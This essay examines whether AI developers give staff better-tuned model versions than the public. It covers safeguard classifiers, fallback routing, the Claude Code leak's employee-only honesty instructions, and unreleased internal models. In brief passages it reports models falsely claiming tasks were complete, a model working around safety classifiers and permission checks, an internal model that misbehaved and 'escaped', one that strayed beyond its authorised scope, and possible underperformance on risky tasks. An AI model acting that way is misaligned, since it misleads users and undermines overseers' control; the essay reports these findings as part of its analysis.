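# Whether AI developers use better-tuned models themselves than they give the public, and how anyone could tell

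## How an internal version and a public version of a model can differ

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one short piece at a time, what should come next. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop the most capable ones and sell access to them through an app or an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. The companies' own engineers and researchers also use the models to write code, run experiments and help build the next model.

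A developer's staff and its customers may use different versions of a model. The internal version is the model, with its instructions and tools, that staff use. The public version is the model, with its instructions, filters and tools, that ordinary customers use. A version gap is a measurable difference in behavior between the two. Developers document some of these gaps openly, and some have an obvious reason, such as trying a new model on employees before selling it. It would be more worrying if the staff version were also more honest or careful and customers had no way to notice. Judging whether that is happening requires knowing what a developer can change, because a product name covers more than a single trained model.

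*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer on how companies should govern the models they use in-house, uses a definition of "AI system" that includes prompts and document stores as well as the trained model, because these strongly influence what the system can do. A commercial product has more parts than these, and its developer can vary each one separately: the raw model's post-training, the system prompt, the setting for how long the model reasons, the numerical precision at which it runs, the classifiers that screen requests, the router that may pass a request to another model, and the surrounding software.

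### The model and its settings

A model's weights are the numbers, typically hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. They hold what the model knows and limit what it can do. A second set of weights is the most expensive variant to keep, because the developer must pay to train it, test it and reserve machines to run it. But training also produces spare sets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (a developer's published document on a model's tests, risks and safeguards) says the company takes "snapshots" during training and runs most of its published tests on the final one. Staff may be using an earlier snapshot, or a successor that customers will get in two months. Different weights leave broad traces, including different test scores, different habits of phrasing and a different date at which the model's knowledge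 stops. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the September update of the pair, gives that date as June 2026.

Post-training is the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, using sample answers and rewards for the behaviour the developer wants. It alters the same weights as the earlier training, but it mainly affects conduct, such as when the model refuses, how readily it agrees with the user, and whether it admits that it skipped a test. Two versions could therefore know the same things and score alike on an exam while one more often reports unfinished work as finished. A second branch of post-training costs far less than a new model. The developer can also leave the main weights alone and train a small add-on set, a method called parameter-efficient fine-tuning, so that the same machines serve both variants. The recurring expense is testing,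 since each branch can go wrong in its own way. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that a company can keep fine-tuning an internal system on its own data, because no outside customer depends on a stable version. These differences are hard to detect because the model's label stays the same and a shift in candour or flattery shows only across many answers.

The system prompt is a standing text that comes before whatever the user types. It can set a tone, rule out topics or tell the model to check its work. Writing a second one takes almost no effort, but it can change the model's behaviour a great deal. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5, it found regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm and weaknesses in child safety, which it largely dealt with by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer app. It also found that the safety instructions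 in the app's prompt improved how the 5.1 models handled harmful requests, in both single questions and longer conversations. A business that calls the same model through the API normally writes its own prompt, so it doesn't get the benefit of such instructions unless it adds them. Two paying customers can therefore already get different behaviour from the same weights. Users sometimes get a model to reproduce its system prompt, but they cannot be sure that the copy is complete or accurate.

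A second setting, reasoning effort, controls how much reasoning the model writes before it answers, and changing it requires no training. More reasoning tends to help on hard problems, up to a point. In a correction to its June card, Anthropic noted that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business task, at "high" effort rather than "max". More reasoning also makes each answer more expensive if it is billed as output. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the announcement of the November update, lists a price of $40 per million output tokens (short pieces of text). At that price, 5,000 tokens of reasoning cost 20 cents and 50,000 cost two dollars. A company that let its own staff run everything at the higher setting would give them a better assistant without changing the model. The evidence would be in response times and token counts, where customers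 can see them.

The two versions can also differ in numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each weight. Using fewer bits makes answers faster and less expensive to produce but rounds the weights more coarsely. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 500 at 4 bits. Rounding can change which words the model picks. The model gives each candidate word a score, and at the standard setting the ratio between the probabilities of two candidates is e^(z₁ − z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are their scores. If rounding shifts the difference between the scores by 0.1, the ratio changes by a factor of e^0.1, or about 10 percent. This usually has no visible effect, but when two candidates are nearly tied, the model may pick the other one, and the rest of the answer can then differ. If each word has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing this way,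 the chance that a thousand-word answer comes out unchanged is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. Most of the changed answers will be just as good. Once a developer has converted the weights and tested the result, the low-precision variant saves money on every request. Customers receive no notice of the change and could detect it only by comparing many outputs statistically.

Developers can also openly offer a model at more than one speed. Anthropic offers an optional fast mode for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly, at double the price.

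### One model, two levels of safeguards

A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block them, so a developer can tighten or remove it without changing the main model's weights. Anthropic has built a product line this way. In June 2026 it released one new model as both Fable 5, which went on general sale with added safeguards, and Mythos 5, which went to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic says the September pair share "identical model weights" and describes the November pair as one underlying model too. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

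The classifiers added for Fable 5 screen for four things: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), and work that would speed up frontier AI development. What happens when a classifier triggers depends on how the user is accessing the model. In Anthropic's apps, an older Opus model (Claude Opus 4.8 at release) answers instead, which Anthropic calls "fallback", and the app tells the user which model handled the request. The main API by default returns a refusal with a machine-readable reason. The customer's software can then retry elsewhere, or the customer can opt in to automatic fallback, which the response records. In some other Claude interfaces, fallback is automatic, the customer cannot switch it off, and the software logs each instance.

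One product name can therefore refer to several models. In Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 handles blocked cybersecurity requests and the newer Opus 5 handles blocked biology requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The developer has to keep those older models running, as well as the classifiers, which make mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers block some harmless work because they are set with a wide safety margin. In early testing, it counted about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with 5.1 (about 60 percent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 percent fewer in biology), and it considers the protection equally strong. Adjusting the classifiers alone can thus noticeably change a customer's experience of Fable.

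Fallback also complicates any comparison of scores. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that Fable 5.1 trailed Mythos 5.1 by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typing commands to a computer, because cyber safeguards triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The gap equals the share of tasks that fall back multiplied by the average drop in success rate on those tasks. A 5.1-point gap could mean that 10 percent of tasks went to a model whose success rate on them was 51 points lower, or that 20 percent went to one about 25 points lower. The public version would be exactly as good on every other task, but someone who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that it was slightly weaker across all tasks.

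Users seem to have made a similar mistake. A post by paddo says many of them concluded that Anthropic had made Fable 5 less intelligent when it came back on sale in July after an export ban. According to the post, an outside benchmarking group then found that the weights were the same but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The post describes this handover as quiet, which fits poorly with the notices in Anthropic's June card, but users can miss a notice in an app or a field in an API response, particularly when a script collects the answers. The post is also secondhand and strongly opinionated, so it is better evidence of what users believed than of how often fallback happened.

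Anthropic's first safeguards for requests about building frontier language models did not use fallback. According to the original wording, which a reader copied into Hacker News' *System Card* thread, these safeguards, unlike the other interventions, "will not be visible to the user". jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises the original card, lists the methods as changes to the prompt, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal signals while it computes an answer) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It gives their reach as roughly 0.03 percent of traffic, in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Both sources are second-hand, but Anthropic's changelog for 11 June, two days after release, confirms that the company replaced an initial version of these safeguards with a fallback to an Opus model.

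In this documented case, a developer made the public version worse at a chosen kind of work with no sign in the answers, though the card announced the practice. It affected very little traffic and, as far as the changelog shows, lasted about two days. Anthropic said it was worried that Claude would speed up other AI developers. That is no reason to handicap its own researchers, so it is reasonable to infer that staff had the unrestricted behaviour. The two versions would then have differed in ability in a narrow field. The case doesn't show whether Fable was less truthful than the staff version in ordinary use.

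Anthropic's staff and outside customers both use Mythos. Outside organisations buy it, and large customers use it indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans code for weaknesses. Anthropic's monitoring of internal deployment found rare cases, under 0.01 percent of the completions it monitored, in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, so the version staff used also had some safeguards.

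### The software around the model

The harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. A model that can only chat may have to guess whether a program works, but the same weights in a harness that can run the program can test it. Internal harnesses can give a model much more access than public ones. Kwon and Casper list access to a company's private code, permission to change experimental code, the ability to start training runs, and connections to other AI systems inside the company. They also point out that employees may be able to rewrite the system prompt or the model's behavioural guidelines. Most of their account describes what companies can do, with few confirmed examples of particular setups.

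Anthropic's cards confirm some differences in controls. One is prefilling, which means writing part of the model's output and letting it continue from there. In its behavioural tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic sometimes prefilled the model's reasoning text as well as its visible answer, and it notes that commercial users do not have this feature. Since Claude Opus 4.6, outside users have also generally been unable to write the start of an answer and have the model complete it. Prefilling helps researchers probe behaviour, but customers who lack it will find those tests harder to repeat, even when the weights are the same.

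Building a second harness takes ordinary software work, or a few lines of code if a single program switches features on for employees. How outsiders can detect it depends on where the program runs. They can inspect code on a customer's own computer, which is how they learned of the employee build of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. If the code runs on the developer's servers, they can detect it only through what the model manages to do.

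### What counts as internal deployment

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks" inside a developer, whether or not customers can also use it. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the company's research, development or operations: AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and upkeep of core infrastructure. They call models that only the developer can use "unreleased models".

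When an AI company's engineer uses the ordinary version of a model already on general sale to repair the company's training code, this is internal deployment under the definition of Charnock and colleagues but not under that of Stix and colleagues. It may qualify under the second definition if the company has given the engineer a special prompt and private tools, because Stix and colleagues count prompts as part of the system and nobody outside can use that combination. Requiring exclusivity is awkward for a study of version gaps, since the interesting comparison is often between two setups of a model that customers can buy. Limiting the term to privileged tasks is also too narrow, because it excludes a press officer using the model to draft an announcement. Here internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Statutes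 have their own definitions of deployment, which matters for disclosure.

### Three kinds of version gap

An internal version may be newer or more capable, so an engineer at the company might use it to solve a programming problem that the public model can't. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of Claude Mythos Preview as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Anthropic calls that model its most capable to date in the accompanying *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April. General customers got a model of comparable strength on 9 June, when Fable 5 came out. This kind of gap opens when a company starts using a new model internally and closes when it releases a comparable one to the public. A staged rollout, in which a company tries a change on staff first, then on some customers, then on all, produces a smaller gap that may last only days.

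The internal version of a model may have fewer safeguards. For example, a company biologist who asks how a virus enters a cell might get a full answer, while a customer who asks the same question gets a refusal or an answer from an older model. The internal version may be no better at biology, and it may also be more willing to help with something harmful, so having fewer safeguards is an advantage only for certain purposes.

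The internal version may be more reliable than the public one, meaning that it more often does what the user asked, reports truthfully what it did and says when it is unsure. Suppose two people each ask an assistant to repair a spreadsheet. One assistant reports that the repair is done but that two formulas remain unchecked, while the other reports that everything works, although it hasn't checked anything. Both may be equally skilled with spreadsheets, so a test of skill can miss the difference entirely.

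Developers measure how honest and reliable their models are. In the behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had other models act out about 2,100 scenarios in roughly 4,100 sessions, and a judge model scored the behaviour on several dozen scales. One scale covers "claiming a task is complete, successful, or verified when it is not", and another covers sycophancy, which is unprompted excessive praise, agreement or apology. Mythos 5.1 did better than earlier models on both. Under pressure it was less honest than recent models, going along more often with system prompts that told it to assert low-harm falsehoods. On factual questions without reference material, it declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The newer model had improved on some parts of reliability and got worse on others, so a staff preview of a stronger model is weak evidence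 that staff get more truthful answers.

This audit is an imperfect guide to the public product because its main scores are for Mythos 5.1. For the comparison with safeguards switched on, Anthropic used a smaller set of about 720 conversation-only scenarios. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, published at the June launch, Anthropic reasoned that Fable's alignment would be similar to that of Mythos because the underlying model is the same. That reasoning is sound for requests that Fable's weights answer, but when a request falls back to an Opus model, the answer has that model's honesty and faults.

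### Helpful-only models

Developers train a helpful-only model to comply with requests, without the training that makes it refuse harmful ones. This different post-training gives it different weights from the public model. Mythos, by contrast, has the same weights as Fable and still refuses malicious requests. Removing a classifier takes away an outer filter but doesn't change the weights.

Researchers want helpful-only models, which lack harmlessness training, mainly because refusals distort test results. If a model refuses to answer questions about pathogens, a tester cannot tell whether it could have answered them, and a low score would be falsely reassuring. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot in its expert attack exercises, in trials of how much the model helps people plan a biological or chemical weapon, and in automated tests on known biological weapons. It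 used the final Mythos 5 for the automated tests on novel weapons because refusals did not lower those scores. Outside evaluators may also receive a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both. Helpful-only models are also good at playing bad actors. In the audit of Mythos 5.1, one of the two models playing the investigator was a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.

Anthropic found that its helpful-only model, despite the name, considered refusing or underperformed on a small fraction of risky biology tasks. The company did not directly compare that version with the final Mythos 5, though it expected their risk-relevant abilities to be broadly similar. Kwon and Casper report that frontier companies often use helpful-only versions in research and development, so some staff can use models that ordinary customers cannot. This is evidence that the internal versions have fewer safeguards,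 but a model that never objects could easily be less careful in its work.

The table has an entry for each combination of layer and the three kinds of gap. Each entry describes what a change at that layer could do if a developer made it.

| Layer | Newer or more capable | Fewer safeguards | More reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The usual source: staff have a later model | Possible, if staff use a snapshot from before the refusal training | Can go either way from one model to the next |
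| Post-training | Extra practice at coding or research | Helpful-only versions | The most direct route: rewards for accurate reports and admitted doubt |
| System prompt | Small effect | Can loosen or tighten refusals | Can ask for checking and candour |
| Reasoning effort | Better results on hard tasks, up to a point | No direct effect | More room to check, with no guarantee |
| Numerical precision | Possible small loss at low precision | No intended effect | Possible small loss, hard to notice |
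| Safeguard classifiers | Affect ability only on the requests they block | The main difference between Fable and Mythos | False alarms interrupt legitimate work |
| Routing | Rerouted requests get the other model's ability | Determines whether a block ends in refusal or a substitute answer | Rerouted requests get the other model's habits |
| Harness | More tools, memory and access to code | Wider permissions | Can run tests before the model reports success |

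## The Claude Code leak: different instructions for employees and customers

The closest documented case of an AI company giving its own staff more careful instructions than its customers came to light by accident. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its coding tool, with a debugging file left in the package. Hindustan Times' *Claude Code leak explained* identifies the file as a 59.8-megabyte source map, which links the compressed program customers install to the readable code the engineers wrote. Chaofan Shou, an intern at Solayer Labs, posted a download link on X, and within hours developers had copied about 512,000 lines of code across the code-sharing site GitHub.

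The leaked code was Claude Code's harness, and Fortune (2026) reported that the leak did not expose Claude's weights. The code can therefore show differences in instructions and tools, but it is not evidence that Anthropic trained a separate model for its staff. In IT Brew's *Anthropic code leak exposed Claude information* (2026), Dean Teffer of the security firm Arctic Wolf called the reaction to the leak "a little bit overblown". Anthropic used copyright claims to take down most of the copies, so much of what the public knows about the code comes from analyses published by people who read it.

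### What the employee version added

Claude Code assembles its system prompt from pieces. *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt* (2026), an analysis published on 4 April, lists about thirty of them. Some go into every session, and others depend on the user's settings. A few depend on whether the user is an Anthropic employee, labelled "ant" in the code.

The most relevant employee-only instruction required the model to "report outcomes faithfully". The model had to tell the user when tests failed, admit when it had skipped a check, and never describe broken work as done. CodeDocs Vault's *Prompts and Guardrails (verbatim)*, which reproduces much of the prompt, shows that the instruction also required the model to state plainly when a check had passed, without needless disclaimers.

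Another employee-only instruction was to speak up if the user's request rested on a misconception, or if the model noticed a bug near the code it was working on. A third was to run the test or script before reporting a task complete. Other employee-only instructions were to write fewer comments in code, and to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more.

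The customer and employee versions also gave the model different instructions on how to write. The customer version told it to go straight to the point, try the simplest approach first and be "extra concise", while the employee version told it to write for a person who could not see most of its tool calls. *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026), a personal blog post, concludes that Anthropic's employees "get a different product". An instruction to be extra concise could plausibly lead a model to drop a caveat such as "I did not run the tests", though nobody has published a test of that.

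Suppose a programmer asks for a fix, and 3 of the project's 40 tests still fail afterwards. The employee instructions told the model to name the failures and show the output. The customer instructions omitted this reminder to be honest, so the model's report depended on its training and on what the customer had asked for. They didn't tell the model to hide the failures, and a well-trained model might report them anyway. The reminder's effect depends on how often the model would report the results incorrectly without it.

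The leaked file also doesn't contain the whole employee prompt. For staff, Claude Code could add a passage fetched from Anthropic's internal settings, and the code didn't include its wording. *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing*, a chapter of an online guide to the leaked source, adds that the same remote setting controlled a list of employee-only models and the default model for employees. Staff could therefore have been using a newer model as well as a different prompt. That would be a gap in capability, which would need separate evidence.

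### How the build process removes the text

A build is the finished program that a company produces from its source code, and one set of source files can produce several builds. Anthropic made an employee build and a customer build of Claude Code. *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing* explains how the employee-only text disappeared from the customer build:

1. In the source code, engineers put a condition in front of the instruction: include this text only if the user type equals "ant".
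2. When they produce the customer build, the bundler (the program that packs the source files together) replaces the user type with a fixed word, "external".
3. The condition now compares "external" with "ant". Both are constants, so the bundler can work out in advance that they never match, and it replaces the whole comparison with "false".
4. Text behind a condition that is always false can never run. The bundler deletes it, including every word of the instruction.

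Programmers call this dead code elimination. They mostly use it to make programs smaller, but here it also kept internal wording out of the public product. In a comment in the source, an engineer warns colleagues to write the condition out in full each time, because otherwise the bundler may not recognise it and may leave the text in.

Customers could not find the employee instructions in their copy of Claude Code because step 2 had removed them. They could have found them if the program had carried both texts and chosen between them at startup. Setting the user type to "ant" on their own computers would not have restored the missing text, and getting the model to recite its system prompt would not have revealed it, since the model had never received those lines. The source map exposed the instructions because it contained the original files, from before step 2.

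Inspecting a public build can therefore reveal a great deal about what customers get but nothing about what staff get. Employees' published work doesn't supply the missing information, because Claude Code has an "undercover" mode that switches on automatically when an employee works outside Anthropic's known internal code repositories. According to *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing*, this mode removes model names from the prompt, leaves out the usual line crediting Claude and tells the model to write its change notes as a human developer would. Anthropic's stated purpose, in the code's comments, is to keep codenames from leaking. As a side effect, outsiders cannot easily collect a reference sample (a set of outputs known to come from a given model) from the internal version.

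Employees probably had the instruction to verify work and customers probably did not, though one source is inconsistent about this. *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing* prints the honesty, misconception and comment-writing rules inside the employee condition, but prints the verification rule outside it, as if everyone received it. The same chapter then states that the condition covers all four rules and lists the verification rule in its table of employee-only text. CodeDocs Vault supports the table, since it places the rule within lines 205 to 213 of the file and labels those lines employee-only. The engineers also wrote a comment above the rule about the need to "un-gate" it after a test, which would make no sense if customers already had it. Most likely, one condition covered both the comment-writing and verification rules, and the chapter's excerpt cut it off too early.

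A stricter rule in the prompt required a second AI agent to check any complex work before the first could report it finished. According to *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt*, this rule depended on a separate feature switch rather than the employee label, so the leak doesn't show whose prompts included it.

### The false-claims figures

In a comment above the honest-reporting instruction, an engineer described it as a mitigation for "Capybara v8", an internal codename, and gave a false-claims rate of 29–30 percent for v8, compared with 16.7 percent for "v4". *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing* places Capybara in the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 series.

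These figures compare two versions of a model, not employees with customers. If both groups had been using Capybara v8, both would have started from the 29–30 percent rate, and the instruction would have lowered the employees' rate by an unknown amount. The newer model's rate was about 1.7 to 1.8 times the older one's, which gives Anthropic a reason to write the instruction.

Anthropic has not published how it produced the figures. The comment doesn't define a false claim or give the number of tasks, and the rate could be a share of sessions, of final reports or of individual statements. Evaluators often choose tasks that make a fault likely, such as repairs that cannot succeed, and a model with a 30 percent rate on such tasks could have a much lower rate in ordinary work. *Inside Claude Code*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the model "makes false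 or exaggerated claims around 30 percent of the time". The one-line comment doesn't support a claim that broad. It does show that Anthropic was measuring this fault and that a newer model did worse than its predecessor.

### A withheld fix or a trial on staff

On a less charitable reading, Anthropic knew a model was reporting false successes more often, wrote an instruction against it, and gave that instruction only to its own employees. The three instructions on honesty, misconceptions and verification total fewer than 200 words, so including them for customers would have made the prompt only slightly longer, although the extra checking would have taken time and tokens. A customer whose assistant wrongly reported that tests had passed could not have known that Anthropic's engineers used a prompt with an instruction against this.

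This reading assumes that customers were using the model with the fault. The comment names Capybara v8 by codename but doesn't show whether that version had gone on sale. If only employees were running it, customers needed the correction less. The reading also assumes that the instruction worked. Anthropic hoped it would help, but that doesn't mean it knew how to fix the fault. *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing* infers from the line about needless disclaimers that engineers had seen a model overcorrect and start hedging results it had confirmed.

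The other reading is that this was a staged rollout, in which employees got the instructions first. The engineers' comment above the misconception and verification rules reads "un-gate once validated on external via A/B". This describes a plan to run an A/B test, which would compare outside users who had the rules with others who didn't, and to remove the employee-only restriction once the test validated the rules.

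This is consistent with Anthropic's general practice. In July 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) published *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. In that interview, Cat Wu said that products go to everyone at Anthropic, and to some early customers, before general release. A feature ships only after it reaches a set number of active users and keeps enough of them. That is a sensible way to find out whether people like a feature, but it could be a poor test of an honesty rule, because users may not feel any more attached to a tool that admits a failure.

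The word limit is better evidence. On 4 April, *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt* listed it as employee-only. On 16 April, Anthropic gave customers the same limit, word for word, then withdrew it four days later because it had made the tool worse at coding. So at least one employee-only instruction moved to customers after a trial, and in that case employees had been using the worse version. Anthropic later quoted the line itself, and the match suggests that the outside analyses copied the leaked text accurately.

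This evidence makes a staged rollout more likely than a policy of reserving honesty for employees. The evidence for a rollout is weakest for the honest-reporting rule, because the comment about removing the restriction does not appear above it. According to *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing*, the rule's end condition is a new model with an acceptable false-claims rate. But that would be a reason to delete the rule rather than extend it to customers, since such a model would not need the reminder. Anthropic may have intended to test the rule on customers as well, but the published excerpts contain no such plan.

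The two readings also overlap, because staff have something customers don't for as long as a trial lasts, whatever the company intends. A few weeks of testing is ordinary engineering, but a restriction that stayed in place long after good test results would look like a decision to keep the improvement inside the company. The comment includes no deadline, and no one outside Anthropic knows when the trial began or what its results were.

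### The April postmortem

By the time of the leak, customers had been complaining for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic responded on 23 April 2026 with a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model and said that the API was not affected.

| Change | Reached customers | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
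|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at the high setting that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at the medium setting but much faster on most tasks. A message inside the program explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic knowingly accepted somewhat weaker answers in exchange for speed, although it writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. It later called the change the wrong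 tradeoff.

The second change was meant to make it less expensive to resume an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit stay available to the model. Anthropic intended to clear the old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Instead, a bug cleared it again at every later turn and kept only the latest block. The model had less and less of its earlier reasoning to work from, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' usage allowances faster.

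The third change was the word limit, which Anthropic added because Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. Anthropic's staff had tested it for several weeks and run a set of evaluations without finding a problem. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or explain whether the 3 percent is relative or in percentage points, but two sentences in a system prompt measurably changed how well the tool worked. Other short instructions, such as the employee-only honesty rules, could have effects of a similar size on honesty, and confirming a difference that small takes many test runs.

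Anthropic admits that its internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the faults at first. The three changes reached different groups of users on different dates, so the complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. The reasoning bug also appeared only in sessions that had sat idle. Differences between what staff and customers were running also contributed. A server-side experiment that only employees received made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the customer build. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

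In response, Anthropic promised to have a larger share of its staff use "the exact public build of Claude Code" instead of the version it uses to test new features. This confirms that many employees had been using a different version, but Anthropic didn't specify the share or set a deadline. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to introduce riskier changes gradually. The postmortem doesn't mention the employee-only honesty rules.

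The episode also shows that a gap between versions can harm customers even when the company has no plan to favour staff. For part of March and April, customers had a worse product, and Anthropic's engineers were slow to notice partly because they were not using it themselves. The promised remedy would also help with deliberate differences, because employees who use the public build every day are more likely to notice what it lacks.

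### What later reached customers

Some of the employee-only text, or something close to it, seems to have reached customers by the summer. The software company Piebald extracts and publishes the prompts from each public build of Claude Code. Its *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026), as of version 2.1.186 on 22 June, lists a prompt that requires "truthful reporting of outcomes", along with two rules on code comments that closely resemble the employee-only ones. The bundler deletes employee-only text from public builds, so anything Piebald finds there is in the program that customers install.

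Claude Code includes some prompts only under certain conditions, so a prompt that is in the program may not be in every session. The list describes each prompt in one sentence, which is too little to show whether the honesty rule kept its original wording. It also doesn't show when customers first got the rule. The restriction could have ended in April, soon after the leak, or in June, more than two months after it.

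The list has no entry matching the instruction about misconceptions. Anthropic may have dropped it, merged it into another prompt, trained the behaviour into newer models or kept it for staff. The list does include a rule that the model must check changes to a website or user interface in a browser before reporting them complete, which covers part of the employee rule on verification.

By July, Anthropic was also using a different system prompt for each model. In Willison's interview, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team said the prompt for Opus 4.8 and later models was 80 percent shorter because long lists of prohibitions and examples had been limiting those models. Older models kept the full prompt. Wu said the rule on verification, for example, had been too strict. The prompt used to tell the model always to verify changes to a program's interface, even when the user only wanted a quick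 change of wording. The newer version asks it to run the app after larger changes.

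## Models kept inside the company: more capable, but are they more reliable?

The Claude Code leak exposed two sets of instructions for the same tool. The difference can be larger when a company's staff use a model that customers cannot get. Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledged having such models in 2026, and there is public evidence about both the capabilities and the behavior of several of them.

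### How far ahead the internal models were

The dates are clearest for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a blog post from AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives 24 February 2026 as the day Anthropic first deployed a version internally. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but offered it only to selected partners. General customers got the comparable Fable 5 on 9 June, so staff had a 15-week lead, although the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced.

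Safety was only part of the reason for the delay. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available. *AI 162 visions of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was "very expensive" to serve and that the company wanted to make it more efficient before any general release. Staff would probably have had the model before the public even if it had posed no hacking risk.

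Anthropic also has a model it doesn't plan to sell, called Model 2 in its August 2026 risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for coding, generating data and autonomous tasks. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company as describing Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so in August staff had a better model than any customer could buy, though apparently not by a wide margin.

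OpenAI's longest documented lead over the public involves an unreleased general-purpose model. In May 2026, the company announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* describes it as a "long-horizon" model, one that works alone for long periods on difficult, open-ended problems. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that the model had misbehaved. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* estimates that one of the incidents happened at least ten weeks earlier, so staff were running the model by about 11 May. Customers still didn't have it on 20 July.

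The gap for GPT-6 Astra was shorter. In mid-August, OpenAI was slowing the model's release because of what it might be able to do in cyberattacks. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named it OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, with suitable tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, with stronger safeguards.

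Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, planned for October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI referred to holding the model back in its 18 November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. Shelving a public release doesn't by itself end staff access to a model.

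| Model | In the company's hands by | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Selected partners from 7 April; the comparable Fable 5 on 9 June |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | About 11 May 2026 | Still unreleased on 20 July |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | August 2026 | No release planned as of 14 August |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mid-August 2026 | Release began on 3 September |
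| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | October release shelved |

For every model except Mythos Preview, the middle column gives a date by which the company must have had it, so these models' true leads may be longer.

The size of a lead in capability is harder to establish than its length in weeks. In its August report, Anthropic is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer register improvements. OpenAI has proposed a different measure, perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, …, p_N to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives each one in four has a perplexity of 4.

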